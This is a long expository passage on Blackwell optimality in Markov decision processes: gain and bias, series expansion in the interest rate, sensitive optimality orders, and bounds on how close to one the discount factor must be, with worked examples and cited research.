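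You could in principle follow the proof literally by computing every stationary strategy's value as a ratio of polynomials and comparing all the pairs. This is manageable for the country, but a process with ten states and ten actions in each has about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of strategies, and you would have to compare each pair from all ten starting states.

Blackwell's paper included an algorithm for finding a nearly optimal strategy, but according to Sladký it worked only in special cases. Arthur Veinott later found a general form of it. Miller and Veinott then gave a constructive proof that a Blackwell optimal strategy exists and an algorithm for finding one. They expanded the discounted value as a series in the interest rate, which lets one compare strategies just below β = 1 without locating any of the points where they cross. *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*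 (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) gives a linear programming procedure that computes the whole list of intervals, finding best strategies over the entire range of discount factors, and another that finds a Blackwell optimal strategy.

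## How does it differ from maximising the long-run average reward?

The most common way to choose a strategy without a discount factor is to maximise the gain, the long-run average reward per period. A Blackwell optimal strategy always does this. But a strategy with the highest gain may not be Blackwell optimal, because rewards received in only a finite number of periods do not affect the gain.

### Why a Blackwell optimal strategy has the highest gain

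As β approaches one, a stationary strategy's normalised value approaches its gain. If σ has a lower gain than τ from some state, it also has a lower normalised value from that state once β is close enough to one, so σ isn't Blackwell optimal.

*When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) quantifies how close to one β must be. The discounted value of a stationary strategy differs from gain/(1 − β) by at most the span of its bias. The bias is the total advantage, beyond the gain, of starting in a particular state, and the span is the largest bias minus the smallest. For the country that always invests heavily, the gain is 8 and the bias is 0 from High, about −6.7 from Medium and −20 from Low, so the span is 20. A country that stays at Medium earns 5 a year forever. Starting from Medium, heavy investment must therefore be better when 8/(1 − β) − 20 exceeds 5/(1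 − β), which means β above 0.85. This bound is cautious, since heavy investment is already better when β is above 5/14, or about 0.36.

Strategies with memory can't achieve a higher long-run average either. The normalised value of any strategy is a weighted average of its average rewards over the first T periods, for T = 1, 2, 3, …, with weights (1 − β)²Tβᵀ⁻¹. As β approaches one, the weight on any fixed number of early T tends to zero, so the lower limit of the normalised value is at least the lower limit of the averages. If the lower limit of the averages were above the gain of a Blackwell optimal strategy, the strategy with memory would have a higher discounted value for β close enough to one, which is impossible.

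### What the average misses

Two of the country's 27 stationary strategies have a gain of 8 from every starting level. Both invest heavily in High and Medium, but one invests heavily in Low and the other moderately. With moderate investment, a country at Low takes 2.5 years on average to reach Medium, instead of 1.67. It earns 1 a year instead of 0 while it waits, but still ends up about 4.2 billion worse off. A one-time loss doesn't change the average over an infinite future, so the two strategies have the same gain. Only the one that invests heavily in Low is Blackwell optimal.

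Such a loss can be arbitrarily large. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) describes this as the standard criticism of the average criterion. A decision maker who cares only about the average is indifferent between receiving a million once and receiving nothing, if the later rewards are the same.

### Expanding the value in the interest rate

To see what the gain leaves out, we can write the discounted value as a series in the interest rate ρ = (1 − β)/β, which falls to 0 as β rises to 1. The formulas are shorter if each reward arrives at the end of its period instead of the beginning. This multiplies every value by β and so doesn't change how strategies compare. Let w = βv. Since β = 1/(1 + ρ), the equation v = r + βPv becomes

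(1 + ρ)w = r + Pw.

The previous section showed that the entries of v are ratios of polynomials in β, so the entries of w are ratios of polynomials in ρ. If no reward is larger than M in size, no entry of w is larger than M/ρ. So ρw stays bounded as ρ falls to 0, and a ratio of polynomials that stays bounded near 0 has a power series there. Dividing that series by ρ gives

w = g/ρ + b + ρy₁ + ρ²y₂ + …

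for every small enough ρ > 0. Each coefficient is a vector with one entry per state. The first is the gain, because ρw is exactly the normalised value (1 − β)v. The second is the bias.

Now substitute the series into the equation for w and match the powers of ρ:

- g = Pg
- g + b = r + Pb
- b + y₁ = Py₁
- y₁ + y₂ = Py₂, and so on.

Each equation in this list leaves some freedom in its newest unknown, which the next equation removes. For example, the second equation stays true if you add the same constant to every entry of b. Let P* be the matrix of long-run frequencies, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the fraction of time that the process spends in s′ in the long run if it starts in s. These frequencies don't change if you wait one more period, so P*P = P*. Multiplying the third equation by P* then leaves P*b = 0, which means that the bias averages zero over the states that the process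 keeps visiting. Similarly, the second equation gives g = P*r, and the later ones give P*y₁ = 0, P*y₂ = 0 and so on. Sladký proves that these conditions leave exactly one solution at every order.

The country that always invests heavily ends up in High and stays there, so the condition P*b = 0 makes the bias from High 0. From Medium, the second equation is 8 + b = 4 + 0.4b, so b = −6.67. The country earns 4 less than its gain each year it is in Medium and takes 1/0.6 = 1.67 years on average to leave, which gives the same shortfall of 6.67. From Low the bias is −20. The next coefficient from Medium satisfies −6.67 + y₁ = 0.4y₁, so y₁ = 11.1. At β = 0.99, where ρ is about 0.0101, the gain, bias and y₁ terms together give v = 793.379 from Medium, and the exact value is 793.377.

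The later coefficients are harder to interpret. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe each one as the bias that the strategy would have if the reward in every state were minus the previous coefficient. They are easier to understand when the process ends in a state that pays nothing. If the payments are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on until then, w is the sum of rₜ/(1 + ρ)ᵗ, and expanding each term gives

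- b = the sum of rₜ
- y₁ = minus the sum of t × rₜ
- y₂ = the sum of t(t + 1)/2 × rₜ.

So b is the total amount paid, and y₁ is lower when the same payments arrive later.

### Three choices that end with nothing

Here are five streams of payments, each followed by zeros forever, with their coefficients.

| Payments | Gain | Bias | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 today | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 today | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
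| 1 tomorrow | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1, −2, 1 on successive days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Getting $2 today has the same gain as getting $1 today, but a higher bias. In the earlier choice between a dollar today and a dollar tomorrow, both the gain and the bias are equal, so you need y₁ to see why a Blackwell optimal strategy takes the dollar today.

Receiving 1, paying 2 the next day and receiving 1 the day after is worth 1 − 2β + β² = (1 − β)². This is positive at every β below one, so a Blackwell optimal strategy chooses it over receiving nothing. But it is worth only 0.01 at β = 0.9 and 0.0001 at β = 0.99, and the two options first differ in y₂.

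### d-sensitive optimality

Arthur Veinott turned these comparisons into a family of criteria in 1969. Each coefficient's order is its power of ρ, so the gain has order −1, the bias order 0, y₁ order 1 and so on. Of two stationary strategies, the better one from a given state is the one with the larger coefficient at the first order where they differ. A strategy is d-sensitive optimal if no other strategy beats it from any state when their coefficients are compared this way up to order d.

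Veinott's definition, which also covers strategies with memory, uses a limit. A strategy σ is d-sensitive optimal if, for every strategy τ and every starting state, the lower limit of

(v_σ − v_τ) / ρᵈ

as ρ falls to 0 is at least 0. For stationary strategies this amounts to the dictionary rule. The division by ρᵈ makes all the terms of order above d vanish. If there is a difference at a lower order, the first such difference grows without limit and determines the sign.

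With d = −1, the criterion multiplies the difference by ρ, which leaves only the gains. With d = 0, it requires the shortfall from the best value to tend to 0, which is Blackwell's "nearly optimal". Others call this bias optimal, and Jonsson calls it 1-optimal. With d = 1, the shortfall must tend to 0 faster than ρ, and so on. A stationary strategy that is d-sensitive optimal for every d is Blackwell optimal, because for each rival and each state, either all the coefficients agree and the values are equal, or the first coefficient that differs is in its favour. Conversely, a Blackwell optimal strategy is d-sensitive optimal for every d, so d-sensitive optimal strategies exist for every d. O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017) call Blackwell optimal strategies "strong present-value optimal".

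The series is convenient but not needed to build the hierarchy. *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, by Cao and Zhang, builds the same hierarchy without discounting, using formulas for how two strategies' averages and biases differ.

Under a dictionary order, a tiny advantage in gain outweighs any difference in bias. Boone and Tuynman give an example in which a learner has to estimate the rewards from noisy observations. One strategy has a gain of 2 and another has a gain of 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is exactly 0, the first is better because of its bias, but if θ is even slightly positive, the second is better. No amount of data can establish that θ is exactly 0, so the learner can never be confident that the first strategy is optimal, even when it is. The learner can still guess correctly with a probability that tends to one, by treating strategies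 as tied when they differ by less than a tolerance that shrinks slowly as data accumulates.

### How many orders are enough?

With n states, comparing the coefficients up to order n − 1 is always enough. The proof below is shortened from one by Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*.

Suppose you follow σ, but on one visit to state i you take another action a and then go back to σ. The advantage of doing this is

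c = r(i, a) + β Σ p(j | i, a) v(j) − v(i),

where v is the discounted value of σ. By Cramer's rule, each v(j) is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 divided by D = det(I − βP), which has degree at most n. So c = F/D, where F is a polynomial in β of degree at most n. Unless F is zero everywhere, it contains the factor 1 − β at most n times. D contains this factor at least once, because I − P has no inverse. So near β = 1, c behaves like a constant times (1 − β)ᵏ, where k is at most n − 1.

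Let τ be the strategy that takes action a on every visit to i and otherwise follows σ. Starting from i, the advantage of τ over σ is c times the expected discounted number of visits to i. That number is at least 1 because the process starts at i. If c were positive for β close to one, this advantage would be at least some positive constant times ρⁿ⁻¹, so σ would not be (n − 1)-sensitive optimal.

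If σ is (n − 1)-sensitive optimal, then for every β close enough to one, no change of action in any state improves on σ. The values of σ therefore solve the Bellman equation at all those β, so σ is Blackwell optimal.

Published versions of this result disagree about the order. Sladký proves it for order n, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, attribute the same order to Veinott's 1969 paper. Gaubert and colleagues cite that paper for order n − 2, which is too low when transitions are random. Suppose a process has two states, and the second gives no reward and is never left. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 1 and always moves to the second state. The other gives 1/2 and moves there with probability 1/2, otherwise staying in the first state. Both actions have a gain of 0 and an expected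 total reward of 1, so they tie at order 0, which is n − 2. But their discounted values are 1 and 1/(2 − β), so always choosing the first action is better at every β below one. The two actions first differ at order 1, where their coefficients are −1 and −2.

When no transition is random, a closer count shows that order n − 2 is enough. A lower order can fail, for example when the choice is between payments of 1, −2, 1 and no payments. That process needs four states, one for each payment and one for the end, and the two options first differ at order 2.

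### Proving existence by improving a strategy

Since a finite number of orders is enough, we can decide which of two actions is better for all β close to one by a finite calculation. This is what makes Miller and Veinott's existence proof constructive. Sladký's version of the proof starts with any stationary strategy σ and solves the equations above for its coefficients. It then expands the advantage c of each action a in each state i. The first terms are

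- order −1: Σ p(j | i, a) g(j) − g(i)
- order 0: r(i, a) + Σ p(j | i, a) b(j) − b(i) − g(i)
- order 1: Σ p(j | i, a) y₁(j) − y₁(i) − b(i),

and the later ones follow the pattern of the last. If the first non-zero term is positive, the action is an improvement at every β close enough to one. In every state that has such an action, switch to it. The new strategy is at least as good as σ from every state, and better from at least one, for every β close enough to one.

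So no strategy can come up twice, and because there are only finitely many stationary strategies, the improvements must stop. When they do, no action has a positive advantage for β close to one, so the final strategy is Blackwell optimal. A later section gives a practical algorithm based on this argument.

### A lower order for deterministic processes

Most ties last far fewer than n − 2 orders when the transitions are deterministic and the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size. Gaubert and colleagues proved in 2025 that an order proportional to √(n(1 + log W)) is enough, where W is the size of the largest reward. The 2026 paper by Allamigeon and colleagues has the same rate of growth but improves the quantities that rate depends on.

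In a deterministic process, a stationary strategy follows a path into a cycle and then repeats the cycle forever. Allamigeon and colleagues use this to write the advantage c as a fraction whose numerator is a polynomial in β of degree at most n, with whole-number coefficients no larger than 8W. A long tie requires this polynomial to contain the factor 1 − β many times. Borwein, Erdélyi and Kós proved in 1999 that this is impossible unless the polynomial has a high degree or large coefficients.

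For example, the payments 1, −3, 3, −1 are worth (1 − β)³ and take four days. If no payment may be larger than 1 in size, the payments 1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, −1 are worth (1 − β)(1 − β²)(1 − β³), which still contains the factor 1 − β three times. But they take seven days, and each extra day needs another state.

With 10,000 states and rewards no larger than 10, the square root is about 180, compared with n − 2 = 9,998. The bound is 180 times a constant that neither paper calculates, so it shows how the required order grows but doesn't give a usable number. It also gives no improvement if the rewards have about as many digits as there are states.

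The method doesn't help when transitions are random, because clearing the fractions from the probabilities can make the coefficients grow exponentially with n. Their logarithm is then proportional to n, so the square root of n times this logarithm is again proportional to n.

### Comparing running totals without discounting

There is a more direct way to compare strategies without discounting, which is to add up the rewards and see which total is ahead. A strategy is overtaking optimal if, against every rival and from every state, the lower limit of its lead in expected running total is at least 0. This appeals to intuition, but such a strategy may not exist. In Jonsson's version of an example by Denardo and Miller, you choose between the streams

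2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

where c is between 0 and 2. The first stream is ahead by 2 − c after an odd number of days and behind by c after an even number, so neither overtakes the other for good.

Veinott proposed averaging the lead over time. A strategy is average overtaking optimal if the lower limit of its average lead is at least 0 against every rival. In the example, the first stream's average lead tends to 1 − c, so the first stream is better if c is below 1 and the second is better if c is above 1. *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (Denardo and Miller, 1968) confirmed Veinott's conjecture that every finite process has a stationary strategy with this property.

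For stationary strategies, average overtaking optimality is the same as 0-sensitive optimality. The equation g + b = r + Pb says that the expected reward in each period is g plus the expected fall in the bias over that period. Adding this up over T periods gives an expected running total of

Tg + b − Pᵀb.

If two strategies have different gains, the lead of the one with the higher gain grows without limit. If the gains are equal, the terms Tg cancel. The terms Pᵀb average to P*b = 0 over time, so the average lead tends to the difference between the biases. Ranking strategies by average lead therefore means ranking them by gain and then by bias.

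According to Sladký, Lippman proved that average overtaking optimality is equivalent to Blackwell's near optimality, and Sladký extended the result to every order and to strategies with memory. The criterion of order 1 sums the running totals of reward and averages one strategy's lead over another in that sum. Each higher order repeats the summation once more.

When c = 1, neither stream in Jonsson's example leads the other on average. The first stream's discounted value still exceeds the second's by 2/(1 + β) − 1, which is positive for every β below one, so only choosing the first stream is Blackwell optimal.

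Jonsson examines whether it is reasonable to break such ties by setting five conditions on how a decision maker ranks streams of rewards. The first is that a stream is better if it gives a larger reward in some period and no smaller reward in any other. The second is that swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference. The other three concern consistency, for example that adding the same stream to both streams being compared doesn't change their ranking. Jonsson proves that if a ranking meets all five conditions, any strategy it ranks best among stationary strategies is also average overtaking optimal among them. The average criterion fails the first condition, since a single extra reward doesn't change the long-run average. Blackwell's criterion fails the second, since it ranks a reward of 1 today above a reward of 1 tomorrow.

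This matters if the rewards are the welfare of successive generations, because the swapping condition then requires treating all generations equally. A planner who accepts that condition has no reason to go beyond order 0, but can still follow a Blackwell optimal strategy, because it is also average overtaking optimal. In the choice between 1 today and 1 tomorrow, that strategy breaks the tie in favour of the earlier generation.

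## How close to one must the discount factor be?

You could look for a Blackwell optimal strategy by solving the ordinary discounted problem with a discount factor β close to one. For the country, any β above 5/8 works. For a new process, you need to know in advance how close to one β must be.

### The cut-off and the threshold

The definition of Blackwell optimality suggests one answer, the smallest β₀ above which a Blackwell optimal strategy stays best. We call this the strategy's cut-off. All stationary Blackwell optimal strategies have the same values, so they share one cut-off. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount optimal strategy is also Blackwell optimal.

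The two numbers differ in Grand-Clément and Petrik's example with three options. Taking 1 today is best for every β from 1/2 up, so its cut-off is 1/2. But the option that pays 8/3 tomorrow ties with it at β = 3/4, so the threshold is 3/4. A program that solves the discounted problem may return any of the tied strategies, so if you know only the cut-off and choose β = 3/4, you may get the wrong option. This is why Grand-Clément and Petrik argue that only the threshold supports an algorithm.

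Above the cut-off, such ties can occur only at isolated discount factors, because two different ratios of polynomials agree at only finitely many points. A β chosen at random above the cut-off would therefore almost certainly work. But people tend to choose round numbers, and at a tie a program may return a strategy that does badly in the long run. Suppose you can stay at home for a reward of 0 or repeat a three-day loop with rewards −9, 24 and −16. One trip has discounted value −(4β − 3)², so looping ties with staying at β = 3/4 and is worse at every other β. If a program returns looping at 3/4, you lose 1 every three days, forever.

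Grand-Clément and Petrik write that earlier papers often overlooked the difference between the two numbers, and they present the threshold as new. Gaubert and colleagues call its existence well known and cite a 2009 paper by Andersson and Miltersen. Allamigeon and colleagues trace it to a 1969 proof by Liggett and Lippman.

The earlier proof that Blackwell optimal strategies exist also shows that the threshold exists. Beyond the last point where the values of two stationary strategies cross or touch, every discount optimal strategy is Blackwell optimal. The threshold is therefore no higher than this point, but it can be lower. In the country example, one strategy invests heavily in Low and another invests moderately there, and both stay at Medium after reaching it. Their ranking from Low reverses at β = 5/7, which is above the threshold of 5/8. This reversal doesn't affect the threshold,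 because always investing heavily is better than both.

Trying a few discount factors won't reveal the threshold, because the ranking of two strategies can change at any discount factors you choose, as in the earlier construction by Grand-Clément and Petrik. For example, payments of 0.9 today, 0.30001 tomorrow and −0.20002 the day after are worth more than 1 today when β is between 0.5 and 0.9999, and less otherwise. The three payments are therefore worth more at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, but taking 1 today is Blackwell optimal.

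### Turning the question into one about roots

The threshold is so high in that example because the payments add up to 0.99999, just under 1. Any bound on the threshold must depend on how small the differences between rewards, or between probabilities, can be, as the earlier example of paying 1 now for a tiny income also showed. The usual assumptions are that the process has n states, its rewards are whole numbers at most W in absolute value, and each transition probability is a whole number divided by M. If the rewards are fractions, you can multiply them all by a common denominator without changing which strategies are best.

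If two strategies tie from some state at a β below one, then β is a root of the polynomial ND′ − N′D from the existence proof. Multiplying by a power of M makes the polynomial's coefficients whole numbers. We then rewrite it in terms of the interest rate ρ, so that β = 1 becomes ρ = 0, and ask how close to 0 a positive root can be.

Cauchy gave a simple answer in 1837. Divide the polynomial by ρ until its constant term isn't zero. That term is a whole number, so its size is at least 1. If no coefficient is larger than H in size, the other terms add up to at most

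H(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = Hρ/(1 − ρ),

which is less than 1 when ρ is below 1/(H + 1). The other terms are then too small to cancel the constant, so there is no root between 0 and 1/(H + 1). For the earlier three-day loop with rewards 3, −10 and 8, the polynomial is 1 − 4ρ + 3ρ². Cauchy's bound guarantees that there is no positive root below 1/5, and the smallest is in fact 1/3, which corresponds to β = 3/4.

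Better bounds can come from polynomials with smaller coefficients or from stronger theorems about roots.

### Bounds from 2009 to 2026

According to Allamigeon and colleagues, Andersson and Miltersen were the first to separate the threshold from one in this way, by applying Cauchy's bound to polynomials in 1 − β. They wanted to show that finding strategies with the best average reward reduces to solving discounted problems, so they only needed a discount factor that can be written in a reasonable number of digits. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008) states a similar reduction as a lemma.

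To bound the threshold for decision processes, Grand-Clément and Petrik used a 1979 theorem by Rump on the distance between any two roots of an integer polynomial. They applied it to ND′ − N′D, which always has a root at β = 1. The theorem is more general than they needed, since only the distance from 1 matters, so their bound is weaker than it could be. In 2025, Gaubert and colleagues estimated the coefficients more carefully and replaced Rump's theorem with Lagrange's bound, which uses the size of each coefficient instead of only the largest.

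These papers all compare every pair of stationary strategies, whereas Allamigeon and colleagues compare only pairs that differ in a single state, which halves the degree of the polynomials and makes their coefficients much smaller. The table shows the interest rate at each bound's threshold when n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1.

| Bound | Pairs compared | Degree | Smallest ρ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson and Miltersen, 2009 | All | 19 | About 10⁻²²⁰ |
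| Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023 | All | 19 | Less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |
| Gaubert and colleagues, 2025 | All | 19 | About 10⁻²⁹ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, 2026 | Differing in one state | 9 | About 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

### Why one changed state is enough

At the threshold, a Blackwell optimal strategy σ and some strategy τ that isn't Blackwell optimal are both discount optimal. Otherwise the threshold could be lower. Every action that σ or τ takes attains the maximum in the Bellman equation at this discount factor, so if we change σ into τ one state at a time, all the strategies along the way are discount optimal too. Since σ is Blackwell optimal and τ isn't, at some step changing one action turns a Blackwell optimal strategy into one that isn't. The strategies before and after that step have the same value at the threshold but not at every β, so the threshold is a root of the polynomial that compares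 them.

Allamigeon and colleagues use this argument for thresholds of other orders, discussed below. Their separate proof for the Blackwell threshold assumes that some strategy like τ is also best at discount factors just below the threshold. That assumption fails when the tie is isolated, as at 3/4 in the three-option example, but the argument above covers that case.

For two strategies that differ only in state i, the sign of the difference from i is the sign of the advantage c from the previous section. With rewards at the end of each period and w for the values,

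c = r + Σ p(j) w(j) − w(i) − ρw(i),

where r and p(j) are the reward and probabilities of the new action. Let D(ρ) be the determinant of M((1 + ρ)I − P). It is positive for every ρ > 0, so multiplying c by D doesn't change its sign. The product Dc is a polynomial of degree at most n with no constant term. Dividing it by Mρ leaves a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and degree at most n − 1.

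Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The coefficient of ρᵏ in D is at most MⁿC(n, k), and in D times a value it is at most WMⁿC(n, k + 1). Allamigeon and colleagues prove this by writing each coefficient as a sum over forests, which are sets of trees in the diagram of possible transitions. The four terms of c then contribute at most

WMⁿ[C(n, k + 1) + C(n, k + 2) + C(n, k + 2) + C(n, k + 1)] = 2WMⁿC(n + 1, k + 2)

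to the coefficient of ρᵏ⁺¹ in Dc. After the division by Mρ, no coefficient is larger than 2WMⁿ⁻¹C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋), where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. By Cauchy's bound, the interest rate at the threshold is at least

1 / (4W Mⁿ⁻¹ C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)).

With n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, the denominator is 4 × 10⁹ × 462, or about 1.8 × 10¹². Any strategy that is discount optimal at an interest rate below the bound is Blackwell optimal. The same bound holds for games in which two players take turns.

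The bound has to cover the worst process of a given size, so it can be far stricter than necessary for a particular one. If we count the country's rewards in half-billions and subtract 9 from each, they are whole numbers between −9 and 10. The probabilities have the common denominator 20, so the bound is 1/(4 × 10 × 400 × 6) = 1/96,000. This guarantees that any β above about 0.99999 is high enough, but the true threshold is 0.625.

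### A process with an extreme threshold

Some processes have thresholds extremely close to one. Allamigeon and colleagues give an example, described here with the signs of the rewards reversed to make it easier to follow. In the starting state, you can stay for a reward of 0 or make an attempt for a reward of −(2W − 1). An attempt succeeds if you pass n − 1 steps in a row, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends you back to the start. If you succeed, you receive 1 in every period forever. Adding W − 1 to every reward puts them all between −W and W without changing which strategy is better.

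An attempt succeeds with probability 1/Mⁿ⁻¹, and the income is worth 1/ρ when it begins. The advantage of one attempt over staying is therefore

1/(Mⁿ⁻¹ρ(1 + ρ)ⁿ⁻²) − (2W − 1),

where (1 + ρ)ⁿ⁻² accounts for the delay. Attempting is better at every low enough interest rate, because a patient person can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. The threshold is the ρ at which the advantage is zero, and it satisfies

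(2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹ρ(1 + ρ)ⁿ⁻² = 1.

Since (1 + ρ)ⁿ⁻² is at least 1, ρ is at most 1/((2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹).

With n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, each attempt costs 1 and has one chance in a billion of succeeding. An attempt is worthwhile only if the income is worth at least about a billion, so the threshold ρ is about 10⁻⁹. The general bound for processes of this size is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, 1,848 times smaller.

For n = 3, M = 2 and W = 1, the equation is 4ρ(1 + ρ) = 1, and its positive solution is ρ = (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207. The threshold is therefore β = 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828. The general bound guarantees only that ρ is at least 1/96, so the threshold is at most about 0.990.

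As the number of states grows, the general bound and this example share the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ but differ by the factor C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋), which roughly doubles with each extra state. Allamigeon and colleagues describe closing this gap as an important open problem. Sharper estimates of the coefficients alone can't close it, because when 2W − 1 is a prime that doesn't divide M, the polynomial in the example has no simpler factors and its coefficients are nearly as large as the general estimate allows.

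Earlier examples were less extreme. In 2013, Boros and colleagues found processes with a single random state in which ρ at the threshold shrinks roughly like 1/2^(n/3), though the rewards in these processes grow with n. In 2025, Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan found a similar rate with rewards of only 0 and 1.

The number of random positions also affects how easily you can find a safe discount factor. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number* (2026) treats models with m moves and k random positions. It lists every product of a reward with at most one probability from each random position, then gives a lower bound on the size of any nonzero whole-number combination of these products. The list has at most 1 + m(m + 1)ᵏ entries, so the method is practical only when k is small.

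### A missing condition

Gaubert and colleagues also used a stronger theorem about roots close to one. It describes a polynomial by its Mahler measure μ, which is the size of its leading coefficient multiplied by the sizes of all its roots, real or complex, that are larger than 1 in size. Let z be a root of an integer polynomial of degree d that has no simpler factors. In the form that Gaubert and colleagues took from a 1995 paper by Dubickas, the theorem says that

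|z − 1| > exp(−(π/4 + ε) √(d log d log μ))

for any chosen ε > 0, provided that d is large enough and no power of z equals 1.

Allamigeon and colleagues point out that this statement omits the condition 0 < log μ < d, which Dubickas acknowledged in a 1998 paper. The process with the repeated attempts shows why the upper limit matters. Suppose n and M stay fixed while W grows through values for which the process's polynomial has no simpler factors. The threshold ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/W, and so does the distance from z = 1 + ρ to one. But μ grows only in proportion to W, so the inequality would keep z at least exp(−constant × √log W) away from one. That bound shrinks much more slowly than 1/W, so the inequality is false for large W.

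Allamigeon and colleagues repair the proof by using Liouville's inequality, |z − 1| ≥ 2¹⁻ᵈ/μ, whenever log μ is at least d or d is too small for Dubickas's theorem. This shows that |z − 1| is at least the smaller of Dubickas's expression and 1/(cμ^1.7), where c depends only on ε and 1.7 is 1 + log 2 rounded up. The 2025 bound still grows at the same rate, but its constants are worse.

If transitions are random, the repaired bound is always weaker than the one from Cauchy's method, because the available estimate of μ grows exponentially with n. The repaired bound is useful for deterministic processes, where the coefficients are much smaller.

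### Deterministic processes

If M = 1, every attempt succeeds, so the process with the repeated attempts no longer has an extreme threshold. The general bound is also much better. For ten states and W = 1, it guarantees that ρ at the threshold is at least 1/1,848.

A deterministic process can still have a threshold very close to one. In fact, any polynomial with whole-number coefficients and a root between 0 and 1 gives such a process. List the coefficients c₀, c₁, …, c_h as the daily rewards of a loop through h + 1 states, and let the decision maker choose at the start between this loop and staying for 0. The value of always looping is

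(c₀ + c₁β + … + c_hβʰ) / (1 − βʰ⁺¹).

The denominator is positive, so the threshold is the largest root of the numerator below one. We then need to know how close to one such a root can be when the numerator has degree n − 1 and no coefficient larger than W.

For example, take a loop of 24 days with rewards of 1 on day 1, −1 on days 2 and 3, 1 on days 13 and 14, −1 on day 24, and 0 on all other days. One trip is worth

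(1 − β) − β²(1 − β¹⁰)(1 − β¹¹).

When β is very close to one, 1 − β¹⁰ is about 10(1 − β) and 1 − β¹¹ is about 11(1 − β), so the trip is worth about (1 − β) − 110(1 − β)². This is positive only when 1 − β is below about 0.01. Without these approximations, the threshold for β is about 0.990, even though no reward is larger than 1.

Borwein and Pinner developed this idea in 1997 by combining a pattern of payments that ties with 0 to many orders with a spread-out pattern that ties to one order more. Allamigeon and colleagues adapt their construction to larger rewards. They show that, for some constant c > 0 and infinitely many n, there is a deterministic process with n states whose threshold satisfies

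ρ < (1/W) exp(−c (n log n)^(1/3)).

In 2024, Asadi and colleagues had found examples in which the exponent grows like n^(1/5)√(log n), which is slower.

In the other direction, the best general bound depends on the size of the rewards. If W stays fixed as n grows, two methods give an upper bound of exp(C√n log n) on 1/ρ at the threshold, for some constant C. One uses Mahler measures. The other bounds the threshold only for comparing strategies up to an order of about √(n(1 + log W)), which is enough for Blackwell optimality by the result in the previous section.

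The Mahler bound is better when W grows moderately with n, and the method that limits the order is better when the number of digits in W is nearly proportional to n. When W has many more digits than there are states, Cauchy's bound is best, and the exponent is proportional to log W + n.

Even for fixed W, the worst known process has an exponent of about (n log n)^(1/3), far below the exponent of about √n log n in the best general bound. Allamigeon and colleagues think closing this gap would probably require determining how many times a polynomial with bounded integer coefficients can contain the factor 1 − β, which is a difficult problem.

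### Thresholds for average optimality and other orders

A planner may want only the highest long-run average reward, or the best bias among strategies with the highest average. The d-sensitive threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount optimal strategy is d-sensitive optimal, where d = −1 means average optimality. This threshold is never higher than the Blackwell threshold, because every Blackwell optimal strategy is d-sensitive optimal.

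For deterministic processes, the threshold for average optimality is much further from one. *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* (Zwick and Paterson, 1996) studies games in which two players take turns moving along the edges of a graph and care about their long-run average payoff. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, its results imply that 1/(1 − β) is at most 8Wn³ at this threshold.

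The n³ comes from the gap between gains and the span of the bias. In a deterministic process, a stationary strategy eventually repeats a cycle of at most n states, so its gain is a whole number divided by the cycle's length. Two different gains therefore differ by at least 1/n². A strategy's normalised value differs from its gain by at most (1 − β) times the span of its bias, and the span is at most a small multiple of nW. So when 1 − β is below a small fraction of 1/(Wn³), the strategy with the higher gain also has the higher normalised value.

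Allamigeon and colleagues extend this to every order. In a deterministic process, the interest rate at the d-sensitive threshold is at least

1 / (4W C(n + 1, min(d + 4, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋))).

When n is large, going from order −1 to order 0 multiplies the denominator by about n/4, and going from order 0 to order 1 multiplies it by about n/5. The table shows the largest 1/ρ that this formula allows for 100 states and W = 1.

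| Goal | Order d | Largest 1/ρ allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | −1 | 6.7 × 10⁵ |
| Best bias as well | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| One order further | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁸ |
| Blackwell optimality | All | 8 × 10²⁹ |

With random transitions, even average optimality can require a discount factor extremely close to one. In the process with the repeated attempts, always attempting has a gain of 1 and staying has a gain of 0 (before any constant is added to the rewards). The two strategies have equal value at only one interest rate, so the threshold for average optimality is the same as the Blackwell threshold. For n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, a planner whose interest rate is one in a hundred million would stay at the start and never earn anything.

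The bound for random transitions keeps the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ at every order. Its other factor depends on d and on how many separate groups of states the process can settle into permanently. In 2025, Gaubert and colleagues proved such a bound only for the case where every strategy leads to a single group, but Allamigeon and colleagues do not need this condition.

A decision maker who accepts an average reward within ε of the best can sometimes use a much lower discount factor. Gaubert and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Wang and colleagues that β = 1 − ε/H is enough, where H measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. The result requires that the decision maker can travel between all the states that the process might keep visiting. The process with the repeated attempts violates that condition, because the decision maker can't leave the state that gives a reward of 1 forever.

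## How can a Blackwell optimal strategy be found?

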